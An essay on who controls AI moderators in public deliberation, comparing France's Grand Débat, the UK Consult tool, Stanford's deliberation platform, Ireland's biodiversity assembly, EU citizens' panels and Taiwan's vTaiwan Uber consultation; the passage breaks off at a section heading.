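# Who controls the moderator? Governing AI systems that run public deliberation

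## What an AI moderator does and who can control it

Public deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons about a public question before anyone records a view or a recommendation. Citizens' assemblies are one form. Another is the Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s. A random sample of the population fills in a questionnaire, discusses the subject in small groups with balanced briefing papers and a chance to question experts, and then fills in the questionnaire again. A consultation is less structured, and people write to the government rather than to one another. Organisers often combine deliberation and consultation, and both produce a lot of text that someone has to sort.

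A public consultation can produce a very large number of written answers. In January 2019 the French government responded to the Gilets jaunes protests with a national consultation, the Grand Débat National, whose online questionnaire contained 78 open questions. *Pour plus de transparence dans l'analyse automatique des consultations ouvertes* (Bellet, Denis and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of written answers at about 5 million. At ten seconds an answer, one person would need roughly eight years of full-time work to read them. In live discussion, somebody also has to make sure that everyone gets a turn. Fishkin describes a trilemma in which a process can usually secure only two of mass participation, equal voice and careful discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, ask whether AI could ease this trilemma.

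An AI moderator is any AI system that facilitates a deliberation or admits, orders, groups, rewords or summarises contributions to it. Some guide a live discussion, while others only sort text and never address participants. Many newer ones use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

The main arguments for using an AI moderator are scale, cost and language. Stanford University's Online Deliberation Platform runs video discussions for groups of 8 to 15 people without a human moderator. Its builders, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), report in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* that more than 30,000 people took part between 2018 and 2025, and that a single event in December 2022 drew 7,863 people from 32 countries, in 19 languages. A citizens' assembly usually has 50 to 200 members. A randomised trial in Finland compared the platform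 with human-moderated groups, online and face to face, and found similar shifts of opinion in all three. The savings are larger still with written responses. Analysing a British government consultation by hand could cost up to £100,000, according to the government web page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The government's AI tool, Consult, sorted the responses to a 2025 review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Without such tools, many contributions would go unread, or nobody would ask for them.

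Those British figures slightly overstate the tool's performance. The press release credits Consult with more than 50,000 responses, but the Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review, considered 4,146 of them separately because they did not follow its questionnaire, and its policy experts read the long submissions from water companies and regulators one by one. The government also reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of human reviewers 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time, but matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. On the F1 score, a standard measure of agreement, Consult reached 0.79 and 0.82, compared with 0.74 between the humans, which is still a good result but a much smaller gap.

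### Who is involved

Four parties can make the decisions. The commissioner is the public body or organisation that orders the deliberation and receives its result. The operator runs the system and sets its prompts (the written instructions to the model), settings and moderation rules. The vendor supplies the software. The developer of the AI model inside that software is often a separate company, such as OpenAI or Google, and settled much of the model's behaviour long before anyone planned the deliberation.

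In the British water review, the commission ordered the analysis, its own secretariat carried it out, and a government department owned the tool. In the French case, the government hired the polling company OpinionWay, which passed the open-ended answers to Qwam, a text-analysis firm with its own software. Bellet and colleagues object that no outsider could repeat the analysis, though they do not question either company's impartiality.

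The French state has since made a different choice for the notebooks that more than 200,000 people filled in by hand, in town halls and elsewhere, as part of the debate. Campus Condorcet, a public research institution, is to transcribe them with AI, remove personal data and put them online by 2027. DITP's *Mise en ligne des cahiers de doléances du Grand Débat national* (2026), a press release from the government's public-transformation directorate, records that citizens' groups and several members of parliament saw public research as a guarantee of independence.

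### The steps and the choices in them

A control point is a step in the process where someone's choice can change the outcome. Most deliberations have about eight, though organisers merge and reorder them. The Stanford platform is a useful guide to several of them because its builders have documented their decisions and often their reasons.

Moderation starts with the question, which a language model can help to word. The model can also identify a side of the subject that a group has neglected and suggest a prompt about it. The commissioner still decides what is up for discussion. In France the commissioner chose four themes, from taxation to the ecological transition, and at least one respondent used a free-text box to protest that all the questions were slanted. On the Stanford platform, the organiser typically prepares three to six items for an hour's discussion and gives each an initial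 share of the time.

The next step is to recruit participants. Software can draw a random sample and balance it by age, region or schooling, but someone has to choose which traits to balance. Someone also chooses the format, which less obviously affects who can take part. A live video discussion excludes people who are not free at that hour or have no quiet room at home, as Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge. Where participation is open, the commissioner may do little of the recruiting. Of the 50,114 responses to the British water review, 48,345 came through campaigns that outside groups such as Surfers Against Sewage had organised.

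Participants also need information. The Stanford system displays arguments on the screen when the conversation reaches them. The organisers vet these arguments beforehand, and the software does not correct false statements or add facts of its own. A chatbot that answered participants' questions would be very different, because part of the briefing would come from the model. On platforms where people vote on short statements, the operator can also enter seed statements, which give people something to vote on before any participant has written a statement.

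The next decision is which contributions to admit. Classifiers can screen far more comments for abuse than any human team could. Someone has to set the threshold, define "off topic" and decide whether the classifier removes a comment or only flags it. At Stanford the software flags harmful speech, and participants can report problems to a human supervisor.

A moderator's decisions about who sees or hears what are harder to notice from the outside. The Stanford builders tried a weighted speaking queue that spread turns slightly more equally, but replaced it with a plain queue that everyone could understand. Their software also privately prompts quiet participants, and these prompts can suggest whichever vetted argument the group has discussed least. In written forums, the order of comments plays a similar role. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite an experiment in which people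 felt better represented when comments moved from views like their own towards different ones. A ranking rule can therefore change how fair a process feels without changing the comments themselves.

Grouping opinions means deciding which of them count as the same. Polis, an open-source program, groups people by how they vote, while other systems group texts by their meaning. For the Grand Débat, Qwam and OpinionWay sorted each question's answers into categories and published the percentages. They labelled between 15% and 30% of the answers to each question unclassifiable. Bellet and colleagues hand-sorted the answers to one ecological question, about who should provide alternative solutions, and found about 7,000 answers, or 4.5%, expressing the view that individuals should do so themselves. The official analysis had no category for that view, although it had categories for less common ones.

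A model can summarise the groups in prose within minutes. The operator decides how long the summary should be and whether it mentions a view that 4% of people hold. Some systems also apply an explicit rule for combining preferences. Tessler and colleagues describe rules ranging from one that weighs all participants equally to one that considers only the most dissatisfied participant. Someone has to decide which rule is preferable, because the choice isn't purely technical.

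The last step is the report to decision-makers, which raises the question of what everyone else gets to see. In a written reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government said that it had taken every contribution into account and that its contractors had supplied detailed notes on method. Bellet and colleagues found little in the study report beyond a reference to powerful algorithms and an assurance that staff had checked the results. The government never released the category assigned to each answer, so contributors could not find out how theirs had been classified. The political scientist Courant argued in *Petit bilan du Grand Débat National* (2019) that, without any ranking of the contributions, the most popular proposals disappeared from view and the government kept control of what would emerge.

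### When one company fills several roles

In a hypothetical town, the council asks residents what to do with a disused bus depot. A university runs the deliberation using a small vendor's software and a large developer's language model. Residents submit two thousand comments, and the filter sets aside 150 as off topic. A researcher skims those 150, sees that 60 are about the price of the town's parking app, and asks the council whether parking belongs in the discussion. The council may well refuse, but it has to tell the researcher so.

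Now suppose the council is short of staff and hires one company to provide the platform, set the moderation rules and write the final report. The same company runs the parking app. The filter is unchanged and sets aside the same 150 comments, but this time nobody outside the company reads them, and the report does not mention parking. This could happen without any employee planning it, because only the company can check its filter and it has no reason to do so.

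The parking comments are a case of agenda-setting, or deciding which questions and options people discuss. The classic account is "Two Faces of Power" (1962), by the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz. Some of their colleagues measured power by who won open disputes, but Bachrach and Baratz argued that keeping an issue from becoming a dispute is also a form of power. Their example was a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. The minutes would show no conflict, just as a summary of the depot deliberation would show no interest in parking.

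Framing is subtler because the matter is still discussed. It means presenting the same thing in words or an order that favour one response. In a 1981 article in *Science*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving none; 72% chose the first. Another group read the same options described by the number of deaths, with 400 people dying under the first programme, and only 22% chose it. An AI moderator that titles clusters or tidies up people's comments makes thousands of similar wording choices. Most presumably have much smaller effects, but nobody compares the different versions.

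A process is captured when it comes to serve those who run, supply or fund it instead of its participants. The term comes from the study of regulation. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This can happen without bribery, because a company with a great deal at stake will follow every detail of a rule, while each voter loses only a little and has no good reason to study it. Something similar could happen with deliberation software, where the vendor knows the settings and the council sees only a contract renewal every few years. Giovanola (2026), in *AI and Democratic Citizenship*, adds a version that doesn't depend on self-interest, in which governments buy AI from a handful of providers and the values built into those products start to determine which kinds of public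 reasoning are available.

Writing about AI and deliberation has not always taken this seriously. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that the field pictures disinterested individuals reasoning together and tends to ignore organised factions competing for power. The essay mainly criticises deliberation as a general model of democracy, and favours lasting groups such as parties and movements instead. But the criticism also applies with some force to the AI systems that run deliberation, since their operators and vendors are organised interests.

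### Deliberate influence, default settings and unnoticed bias

Steering is any shift in a group's decision that the moderator causes, whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers have begun to measure it in live groups. It can be deliberate, or it can result from default settings or an unnoticed bias in the model. These causes need different remedies, because a ban on manipulation would not fix a careless default, and publishing every setting would not reveal a bias the operator does not know about.

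An operator can deliberately influence a moderator by adding a sentence to its prompt. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) instructed nine language models to write faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning summaries of news. The models' text tended towards the centre overall, and Grok 4 was by far the most ideologically expressive. A slanted instruction therefore probably has more effect on some models than on others.

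Default settings can change the results without any such instruction. Bellet and colleagues took the official categories for one Grand Débat question, on whom people trust to represent them, and sorted the answers into them again using four standard ways of turning text into numbers. They kept the share of unclassifiable answers constant. The category for conditions of trust received 12.7% of answers under one method and 34.7% under another; the official figure was 2.6%. Nobody picks one of these methods to change a political finding, and most commissioners would not know that a choice had been made.

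Model bias is the hardest to see. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) argues that models trained to summarise news articles and official reports may pass over comments in informal language, and so favour people with more schooling. This is more a plausible worry than a finding, but researchers have measured how summaries treat minority opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models, and on two questions that the researchers examined closely, the summaries represented self-described minority opinions less well than the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for a question about tariffs and was about 0.02 for one about AI in daily life. These gaps are small, and they come from an automated judge that agrees only moderately with human raters, but they are well above the 0.001 to 0.002 that the researchers got when they split opinions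 at random.

The direction of a bias is hard to predict. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports tests in which models summarised equal numbers of left, centre and right-leaning news articles. The summaries under-represented the centre, roughly the opposite of what Kennedy and colleagues found with a different task. Llama 3 models leaned right, small Qwen2.5 models leaned left, and the largest Qwen2.5 model leaned centre-right.

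Operators also can't rely on a model's stated opinions to predict how it will slant people's writing. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports an experiment in which models were told to improve people's posts while preserving their meaning. Google's Gemma 3 shifted the stance of the posts on every topic tested, towards support on all but atheism. Across models and topics, the opinions models gave when asked directly correlated only moderately with the slant they introduced (r = 0.41). An operator who asks a model about abortion and gets a balanced reply has therefore learned fairly little about how it will change the stance of people's posts on the subject.

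## Citizens' assemblies: who controls human organisers and facilitators

Human facilitators have biases too, and so do the people who hire them. Organisers of citizens' assemblies have had decades to find ways to limit the influence of these biases. Some of their checks would work equally well on an AI moderator, but others depend on having many human facilitators.

### How an assembly works

The organisers of a citizens' assembly use a lottery to pick a group that broadly represents a community. The group studies a public question and makes recommendations. *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, from DemocracyNext, a non-profit institute that promotes the method, cites an OECD count of 733 such processes between 1986 and October 2023. The count includes smaller versions known as juries or panels.

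A public authority normally sets the question. Organisers then send out invitations and draw the members from those who reply, balancing them by traits such as age and region. Over several meetings, the members hear from experts and interested parties and talk in small groups, each with a facilitator. Someone turns the notes from these discussions into draft recommendations, which the members amend and vote on. The authority then decides how to respond to the recommendations.

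Several groups share control of a citizens' assembly. The commissioning authority controls the agenda, the organisers choose most of the evidence, the facilitators influence who speaks and for how long, and whoever drafts the recommendations decides which remarks become proposals. KNOCA (2022), a network of people who work on climate assemblies, warns commissioners that they frame the issue through an assembly's whole design, not just through the wording of the question.

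### Ireland's assembly on biodiversity loss

Ireland has held five citizens' assemblies since its Constitutional Convention, and they have contributed to several constitutional changes. The assembly on biodiversity loss, which met between May 2022 and January 2023, is a useful case because its official report and its chair both describe in some detail how it worked.

The government chose the topic of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Biodiversity Loss, and both houses of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, set its terms. According to the assembly's official report, 99 members of the public and a chair were to examine how the State could improve its response to biodiversity loss, ideally within nine months. Serving national politicians and lobbyists could not be members. The members could not change the question, but they could decide how to divide up the subject, and they agreed to leave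 climate change mostly aside because an earlier assembly had dealt with it.

Political bargaining can shape such terms. The Constitutional Convention had included both politicians and randomly selected citizens. Saintraint (2026), in *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, traces the later switch to citizen-only membership back to coalition talks, in which an independent member of parliament agreed to back a minority government only if an assembly considered abortion.

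The Taoiseach, Ireland's prime minister, appoints the chair. Micheál Martin chose Aoibhinn Ní Shúilleabháin, a science communicator and broadcaster who at first declined because she felt unqualified. In *Reflections from the Chair* (2026), she writes that "a lot of power comes with the role" and that no formal document beyond the terms of reference sets out what a chair does. She oversaw the programme, had to make sure that the briefings, experts and facilitators were impartial, and drafted recommendations with the secretariat.

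The secretariat consisted of civil servants on loan, and funding and coordination came through the department of the Taoiseach (prime minister). Ní Shúilleabháin considers the arrangement independent because parliament steps back from decisions once it has set the terms. Saintraint is less comfortable with it. The OECD advises that a team at arm's length from the commissioning authority should run the process, but in Ireland the Taoiseach appoints both the chair and the secretary. Civil servants she and a colleague interviewed replied that the public already trusts them to run core institutions. Ireland also has few specialist firms of its own, and hiring commercial contractors would raise a different concern about who controls the process.

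The biodiversity assembly showed little sign of deferring to the government that set it up. In one of its first recommendations, it said the State had "comprehensively failed" to fund, implement and enforce biodiversity law adequately. The Irish Times' *Citizens' Assembly on biodiversity loss highlights State's failure to address crisis* (2022) reported that members also called for a referendum on protecting nature in the constitution, with 83% in favour. A government can avoid unwelcome advice more simply by not convening an assembly. No other body can convene one, and Saintraint noted in January 2026 that the current government had not done so.

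Polling companies had previously recruited members door to door. This time, the organisers wrote to 20,000 randomly chosen households and received 2,130 valid applications. A second lottery then selected 99 members to match census figures for gender, age and region. The organisers took some account of language and occupation but not of opinion, so people who already cared about nature may have been more likely to apply and therefore to get in. They also used occupation as a stand-in for disability, but the final group included nobody who was unable to work because of permanent sickness or disability.

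An advisory group of seven experts helped the chair plan the programme. Of the 87 speakers, 23 came from non-governmental organisations, 16 from agriculture and business and 10 from universities. Members of the advisory group gave a further eight talks, so some of those advising on the evidence also presented it. Six assembly members volunteered for a steering group that commented on each draft programme. Assembly members could also change the plan. For example, the chair included a session on the rights of nature only after they asked for it.

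Much still depended on the organisers' initiative. Before the first full weekend, the chair and secretariat travelled to the Ploughing Championships, the country's largest agricultural show, where Ní Shúilleabháin personally invited farm groups to address the assembly. All the national farming associations eventually did so. A chair less concerned about farmers' distrust could probably have skipped the trip without breaking any rule.

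An outside agency, Quality Matters, employed the facilitators and note-takers, one of each at every table. Members spent 21 and a half hours in round-table discussions, compared with just under 13 hours of presentations. Ní Shúilleabháin writes that the assembly live-streamed all its sessions, but its rules excluded the round tables, so outsiders could not watch the discussions that led to the recommendations.

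The chair and secretariat drafted the recommendations from the table notes, aiming for what the official report calls "a proportional representation of ideas". This gave them considerable discretion over which remarks to merge and how strongly to word the result. Members then edited the drafts and could propose others. They adopted 73 general recommendations by consensus and voted on 86 that were more specific, finishing with an online ballot in which 98% took part.

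The terms of reference also required the government to respond to every recommendation and to give a timetable for any it accepted. A cross-party parliamentary committee backed all 159 recommendations. In 2024 the government supported all but ten, though supporting them is much easier than carrying them out.

### The European Citizens' Panels and their critics

In the European Union, the body that commissions the panels stays closer to the process. After the Conference on the Future of Europe, which brought together hundreds of randomly selected citizens, the European Commission decided to hold panels before its own major legislative proposals. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Assessing the European Citizens' Panels* (2023) covers the three pilots, on food waste, virtual worlds and learning mobility, which ran from December 2022 to May 2023. Facilitators and their assistants summarised the discussions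 in a database. The organisers' staff then pooled the groups' proposals and drew up the final set that the panel voted on.

The political scientist Alvaro Oleart objects to the organisers' discretion and, in *Mass politics and collective actors in EU democratic innovation*, also argues that the private consultancies that ran the panels under EU contracts were selling a form of politics unconnected to the wider public. Parties, trade unions and social movements can mobilise their members and must answer to them. Randomly selected citizens take part as individuals and go home when the panel ends, so the Commission risks little by ignoring them. Critics call this depoliticisation, because it turns a conflict between organised interests into a problem that reasonable individuals can solve over a few weekends. *'Technocratic democratisation'* (Gjaldbæk-Sverdrup, Nicolaïdis and Palomo Hernández,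 2023) likewise describes the panels as inherently top-down. Critics of the Habermas Machine, an AI that drafts a group's common statement, go further and object that its participants do not argue with one another.

The Commission noted with pride that the earlier Conference's recommendations covered about 80% of its work programme, according to FEPS's *Democracy without Politics in EU Citizen Participation*, a review of a book by Oleart. Oleart thinks the method was always going to produce that result. He may be right, but the figure can't prove it, because the overlap would also be high if the work programme was popular or if the recommendations were vague enough to match almost anything.

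Practitioners reply that assemblies need not bypass organised groups. KNOCA's *Making the Most of Climate Assemblies* describes how civil society organisations can sit as advisers on an assembly's governing bodies, provide evidence, act as watchdogs and later campaign for the recommendations. The farm associations and environmental groups in Ireland filled at least some of these roles. *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies*, from People Powered, a network that supports public participation, adds that people who only hear about an assembly tend to trust government more and become more willing to take part in politics. If so, assemblies might strengthen mass politics instead of replacing it.

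This answers only part of the objection. A farm association can give a five-minute talk only if the organisers invite it, and it cannot vote. Some proposals would give elected politicians a larger role. *Consulting Citizens?*, an article on the blog of the European studies journal JCMS, suggests involving members of the European and national parliaments in transnational assemblies, since many politicians distrust designs that sideline them. That would connect a panel to parties, but facilitators would have to stop experienced politicians from dominating the table discussions.

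### How much influence have researchers measured?

There is little evidence on facilitators. The clearest experiment took place in 2007 in a Yale University politics course whose 107 students voted on their own coursework. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, divided the students into 24 groups, each with a graduate student as facilitator, and randomly chose which facilitators would take sides. Those facilitators read out three scripted statements during a 15-minute discussion and could nod or shake their heads. The students did not know they were in an experiment, and their votes were binding.

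In groups with a neutral facilitator, 17% of students voted for a long final paper over a series of short ones. When the facilitator argued for the long paper, its support was 20.5 percentage points higher. Arguing for the short papers, which most students already wanted, raised support for them by 14 points, but the effect was weakly significant and did not hold up once the researchers controlled for students' initial preferences. In a second vote, on exams, arguing for the unpopular option cut support for the popular one by about 20 points.

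These are large shifts for so little intervention. But the facilitators stated their opinions openly, which a facilitator in a citizens' assembly should never do. They also gave reasons, so some students may simply have found the argument convincing. Open partisanship occurs elsewhere too. One of the two researchers attended weekly meetings on the city budget in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and saw moderators interrupt, shout at and threaten participants.

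A larger study, *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2011), reached a similar result. It examined a national discussion of economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe. The organisers had randomly selected the moderators from a pool of civil society leaders and officials. Differences between these moderators explained more than a third of the variation in outcomes, according to Spada and Vreeland, and opinions moved towards the moderator's preferences. Researchers recorded those preferences a week after the meetings, so a group could also have influenced its moderator.

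By contrast, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues found no facilitator effects when they invited a nationally representative sample of Tanzanian voters to discuss how to use natural gas revenue. Deliberation did change opinions, for instance by raising support for selling gas abroad instead of subsidising fuel at home. In an earlier experiment, Farrar and colleagues compared active with passive moderators, none of whom expressed a view, and found no robust difference in participants' opinions afterwards.

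Facilitators may have considerable influence when they hold or express a view on the outcome, and little when they keep to a neutral role. Four studies in such different settings can't settle this, and none of them isolated the effect of a chair, a secretariat or a list of witnesses.

Facilitators may also change how people argue without changing what they conclude. The Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland* found that facilitators in the national assembly asked members for reasons more than twice as often online as in person, and that members gave more reasons when asked. It also found that 97% of contributions mentioned no expert opinion. This is a reason not to assume that whoever picks the experts controls the result, although members may have absorbed more from the experts than they cited.

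### Which safeguards survive when one AI replaces many facilitators?

The OECD has drawn up good practice principles from practitioners' experience, and DemocracyNext's guide builds on them. The main safeguards are a published remit, independent facilitation, balanced evidence and a duty to respond. In the Irish case, members' control over the programme and the text was another safeguard.

A published remit works as well with an AI facilitator as with human ones, but it covers less of what guides the facilitator. Human facilitators read the remit and interpret it with some common sense. An AI facilitator also has a prompt, which may define what counts as off topic or when to move a group along. If the organisers publish the remit but keep the prompt private, the public sees only the more general instructions.

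Independent facilitation is the safeguard most weakened when an AI replaces human facilitators. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* assigns facilitation to people with expertise in citizen deliberation, and a large assembly needs many of them. Suppose there are sixteen tables, and each facilitator unintentionally shifts support for a proposal up or down by about 8 percentage points. If these shifts are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the typical effect on the whole assembly is 8 divided by the square root of 16, or 2 points. If one equally biased AI runs every table, the whole assembly shifts by 8 points. Comparing the tables would not reveal this bias, because they would all have shifted in the same direction. The real difference is probably smaller, since a single agency may have trained all the human facilitators and given them similar habits.

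The twelve facilitators in the Yale experiment showed no detectable individual differences, which Spada and Vreeland attribute to their shared script. A common prompt could similarly make the tables more consistent, while spreading any slant in the prompt to all of them.

Having many facilitators also protects against deliberate steering. An organiser who wanted sixteen facilitators to favour one option would have to tell them so, and any of them could refuse or call a journalist. An organiser could steer an AI facilitator by adding one unseen sentence to its prompt. Hiring an outside agency, as Ireland did, therefore achieves little if the secretariat can still edit the prompt. However, an AI facilitator can keep a complete record of its interventions, and outsiders can test it before the assembly meets, which is hardly possible with a person.

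Whether the evidence stays balanced depends on what the AI is allowed to do. The RSA, a British charity that has supported local assemblies, recommends letting the public nominate speakers and including people with experience of the issue as well as academics. An advisory group can still vet those speakers when an AI facilitates the table discussions. In Ireland, members drafted questions at their tables and put them to the speakers in a separate session. If the AI answers such questions itself, members hear evidence that no advisory group has vetted, and each table may hear something different.

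The duty to respond still applies when an AI facilitates, because it binds the government and not the facilitator. But it is worth less if members don't regard the recommendations as their own. Ní Shúilleabháin has had to defend the Irish assembly against critics, including some in state agencies, who questioned how much the members knew and how they had reached their conclusions. An AI-written draft would give such critics another argument.

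Members' control over the text is therefore the check most worth keeping. Whether the facilitator is a person or a program, members can reject a clumsy draft, demand a missing session and vote by secret ballot. But each member has heard the discussion at only some of the tables, so most will have no way of noticing if the draft omits a point raised at another table, whether a civil servant or a language model wrote it.

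## Taiwan: from the Uber consultation to AI-assisted deliberation

Governments set up the Irish and European assemblies and chose who would run them. In Taiwan, a minister asked for a new way to consult the public but left the rules and the software to volunteers from outside government. Their process, vTaiwan, became one of the most cited examples of digital democracy, largely because of a 2015 consultation about Uber.

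### How vTaiwan began

In spring 2014, students and activists in Taiwan's Sunflower Movement occupied parliament for more than three weeks and derailed a trade agreement with China. People from g0v ("gov zero"), a civic technology community formed in 2012, played a leading part. Liz Barry writes in *vTaiwan* (2016) that g0v came out of the movement with more public credibility than the government.

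That December, Jaclyn Tsai, a minister without portfolio who handled technology policy, went to a g0v hackathon and asked for a platform on which the whole country could discuss policy. According to Barry, she offered binding consultation in return, meaning government decisions would follow the views people expressed there. No law backed her promise. Tsai later explained that the volunteers set all the procedures, while she made sure ministries answered questions within seven days.

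The volunteers began with an ordinary web forum, which took three of them working full time to moderate. They then switched to Polis, where people vote on one another's statements but cannot reply to them. By 2016 vTaiwan had four stages. First, organisers publicised a Polis survey through Facebook advertisements and interested groups. Officials and academics then responded to the results in a broadcast public meeting. Next, volunteers and officials jointly ran a broadcast meeting of stakeholders. Finally, the government either committed to the points of consensus or explained, point by point, why it could not yet act on them.

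### The Uber consultation

Uber entered Taiwan in 2013 and soon came into conflict with taxi companies, mainly over UberX, a service in which people drive passengers in their own cars. Several government bodies asked vTaiwan to take up the dispute, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Join platform & vTaiwan* (2022), and g0v's facilitators helped define the topic and contacted drivers, taxi firms and policymakers. Until then, vTaiwan had relied on getting every domestic interest to join a working group. Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer who helped run the consultation and later became digital minister, has said this approach did not work for Uber.

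The original consultation page, *UberX 自用車載客*, described UberX as part of a fast-growing, innovative kind of service that offered different choices and experiences, then asked whether it had to obey the same laws as taxis and car-rental firms. This wording was friendlier to Uber than to its critics, many of whom thought the company was simply breaking the law. Moats and Tseng also argue in *Sorting a Public* that a yes-or-no question makes people more likely to split into two camps. The organisers could instead have asked how the government should regulate Uber.

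Moats and Tseng obtained the platform's daily records, so they could see what the moderator did as well as how people voted. Two weeks before official voting opened on 15 July, the moderator entered ten seed statements. Three let people identify themselves, for example as taxi drivers. The other seven proposed specific measures, including that Uber pay tax locally, that its drivers have insurance and that drivers be able to work for more than one company.

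The moderator also deleted and reworded comments throughout the first few days. On the second day, several users complained that Uber was operating illegally and that the government was failing to stop it. The moderator deleted four comments, possibly for being too long, and probably wrote the shorter one that followed. It called on the government to suspend Uber's business but added that citizens did not have to express their opinions. That statement eventually received more negative votes than any other. If the moderator did write it, some of those voters may have been reacting to the new wording rather than the original complaint.

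The software sorted voters into four groups on the first day but only two by the third. Polis's developers later described these two as for and against Uber. Many people in each group still voted for statements that were popular with the other. Moats and Tseng suspect that showing participants two distinct camps hardened the division, but they can't separate this effect from polarisation that was already under way. Their map of the voting leaves out negative votes, so it may understate how divided people were.

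According to the voting records, 1,737 people cast 47,539 votes on 196 comments over the month. Bertelsmann Stiftung reports more than 4,500 people and 145 opinions. Deleted comments might explain the lower number of opinions but not the higher number of people, and the voting records are the safer source.

The moderator helped participants find some of their common ground in the Uber consultation. In the usual account, from press coverage such as MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), the two camps then competed for support by writing statements on which everyone could agree, about matters such as passenger safety and insurance. They ended with seven that had almost universal approval, including calls for fair regulation, for the registration of private passenger vehicles, and for drivers to be free to join several fleets and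 platforms. But before voting opened, the moderator had entered the statement about insurance and one very similar to the statement about drivers. Participants could have voted these seed statements down, so their support was real.

On 27 August 2015, Jaclyn Tsai convened a public meeting, whose transcript is on archive.tw (2015). Officials from three ministries attended, as did academics, several Uber representatives, Taiwan Taxi and the head of a taxi trade association, but nobody introduced themselves as an Uber driver. Tang presented the results and admitted that some of the joint recommendations contradicted one another. The transport ministry spoke for 15 minutes, and Tang gave Uber the same amount of time.

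The transport official spoke first, calling Uber an upmarket version of the illegal taxis Taiwan already had and saying that newcomers were welcome to enter the licensed industry. Uber's managers then picked out the survey results that suited them, such as wide support for new regulations. The most useful exchange was about the NT$20 million in insurance cover that Uber had promised in its presentation. A participant repeatedly asked which company had issued the policy. Uber's representatives had not brought the policy with them, and someone on their side promised to send it to the minister's office.

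The government pledged to let high-end, app-based taxis operate as long as they did not undercut metered fares, and to drop the rule that taxis must be yellow. Apps would have to show the driver's identity, an estimated fare and customer ratings, and the tax on each ride would have to be reported to the finance ministry. Moats and Tseng credit the consultation with changes to several transport regulations. But it's hard to tell how much it changed the transport ministry's position, because the ministry's official had told the August meeting that the government was already discussing a category of high-grade taxis.

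The consultation also did not settle the dispute with Uber itself. In November 2016 the government was considering removing Uber's app, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber protests legal battle in Taiwan, as government ponders app removal*. FPRI's *Uber's Taiwan Trauma* (2017) describes the two sides still exchanging lawsuits and open letters early the next year.

### Why vTaiwan lost influence

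Another early success never became law. In March 2016, about 450 people used vTaiwan to discuss online alcohol sales, on which merchants and child-protection groups had been deadlocked for years. They agreed on limits such as payment by credit card and collection from convenience stores, and the government sent parliament a draft bill within weeks. President Tsai Ing-wen's administration then took office and withdrew all pending bills, and this one was never reintroduced. MIT Technology Review attributes the withdrawal to the new president's wish to set her own agenda, so the bill probably failed for reasons unrelated to its contents.

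Jason Hsu, who helped to create vTaiwan and became an opposition legislator, called it "a tiger without teeth" because the government did not have to follow the results. The government could also decline to submit a subject. It used vTaiwan only for the digital economy, reasoning that people interested in such questions were comfortable with an online platform. C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, wanted the government to try it on pensions and labour law, which mattered to far more people.

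vTaiwan depended on having a supporter in the cabinet because the cabinet had no legal duty to respond to its consultations. In a January 2020 interview on archive.tw, Tang, who became digital minister in October 2016, described the role as making sure that the right officials turned up. Tang told another interviewer (archive.tw, 2025) that the post came with no budget, and that paying for official travel had meant remortgaging a house. A clause in a digital communications bill would have required the cabinet to respond to consultations like vTaiwan's, but parliament did not pass it. Tang said this was for a technical reason, that the president had since promised a separate digital ministry.

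Beth Noveck, who studies technology and government, quotes Hsu in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* as later saying that nobody had used vTaiwan for a major decision since 2018 and that legislators did not take it seriously. Tang's interview broadly supports him, since the one current case Tang mentioned, on electric scooters, had produced agreement among stakeholders but no regulation. Tang saw this as a change of purpose, because vTaiwan's weekly meetings now produced experiments for other institutions to adopt. One result was a law that lets financial companies test new services under looser rules.

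The main beneficiary was Join, a platform that the government launched in 2015 and runs itself. Anyone legally registered in Taiwan can start a petition there, and if 5,000 people support it, the responsible agencies must give a reasoned reply. In one early case, a group of businesswomen gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks for a petition to lift restrictions on menstrual cups, and the authorities agreed in March 2017. By June 2022, users had made 13,853 proposals, and 289 of them, about 2%, had reached the threshold.

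Join lets citizens choose the subject, which vTaiwan's dependence on ministers made difficult, but officials keep some control over what follows. According to Tang, officials called participation officers vote each month on which two cases will go through a fuller process, which career civil servants facilitate. Discussion can also move away from what petitioners want. A proposal to cane drunk drivers and sex offenders attracted more than 10,000 voters, but the statements that won broad agreement were about prevention, including measures such as alcohol locks for cars. A process designed to find consensus will tend to favour less controversial proposals. Caning may have been the wrong question, as MIT Technology Review suggests, but the people who wanted it might reasonably feel that the process had changed the subject.

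### The figures of 200,000 people and 26 issues

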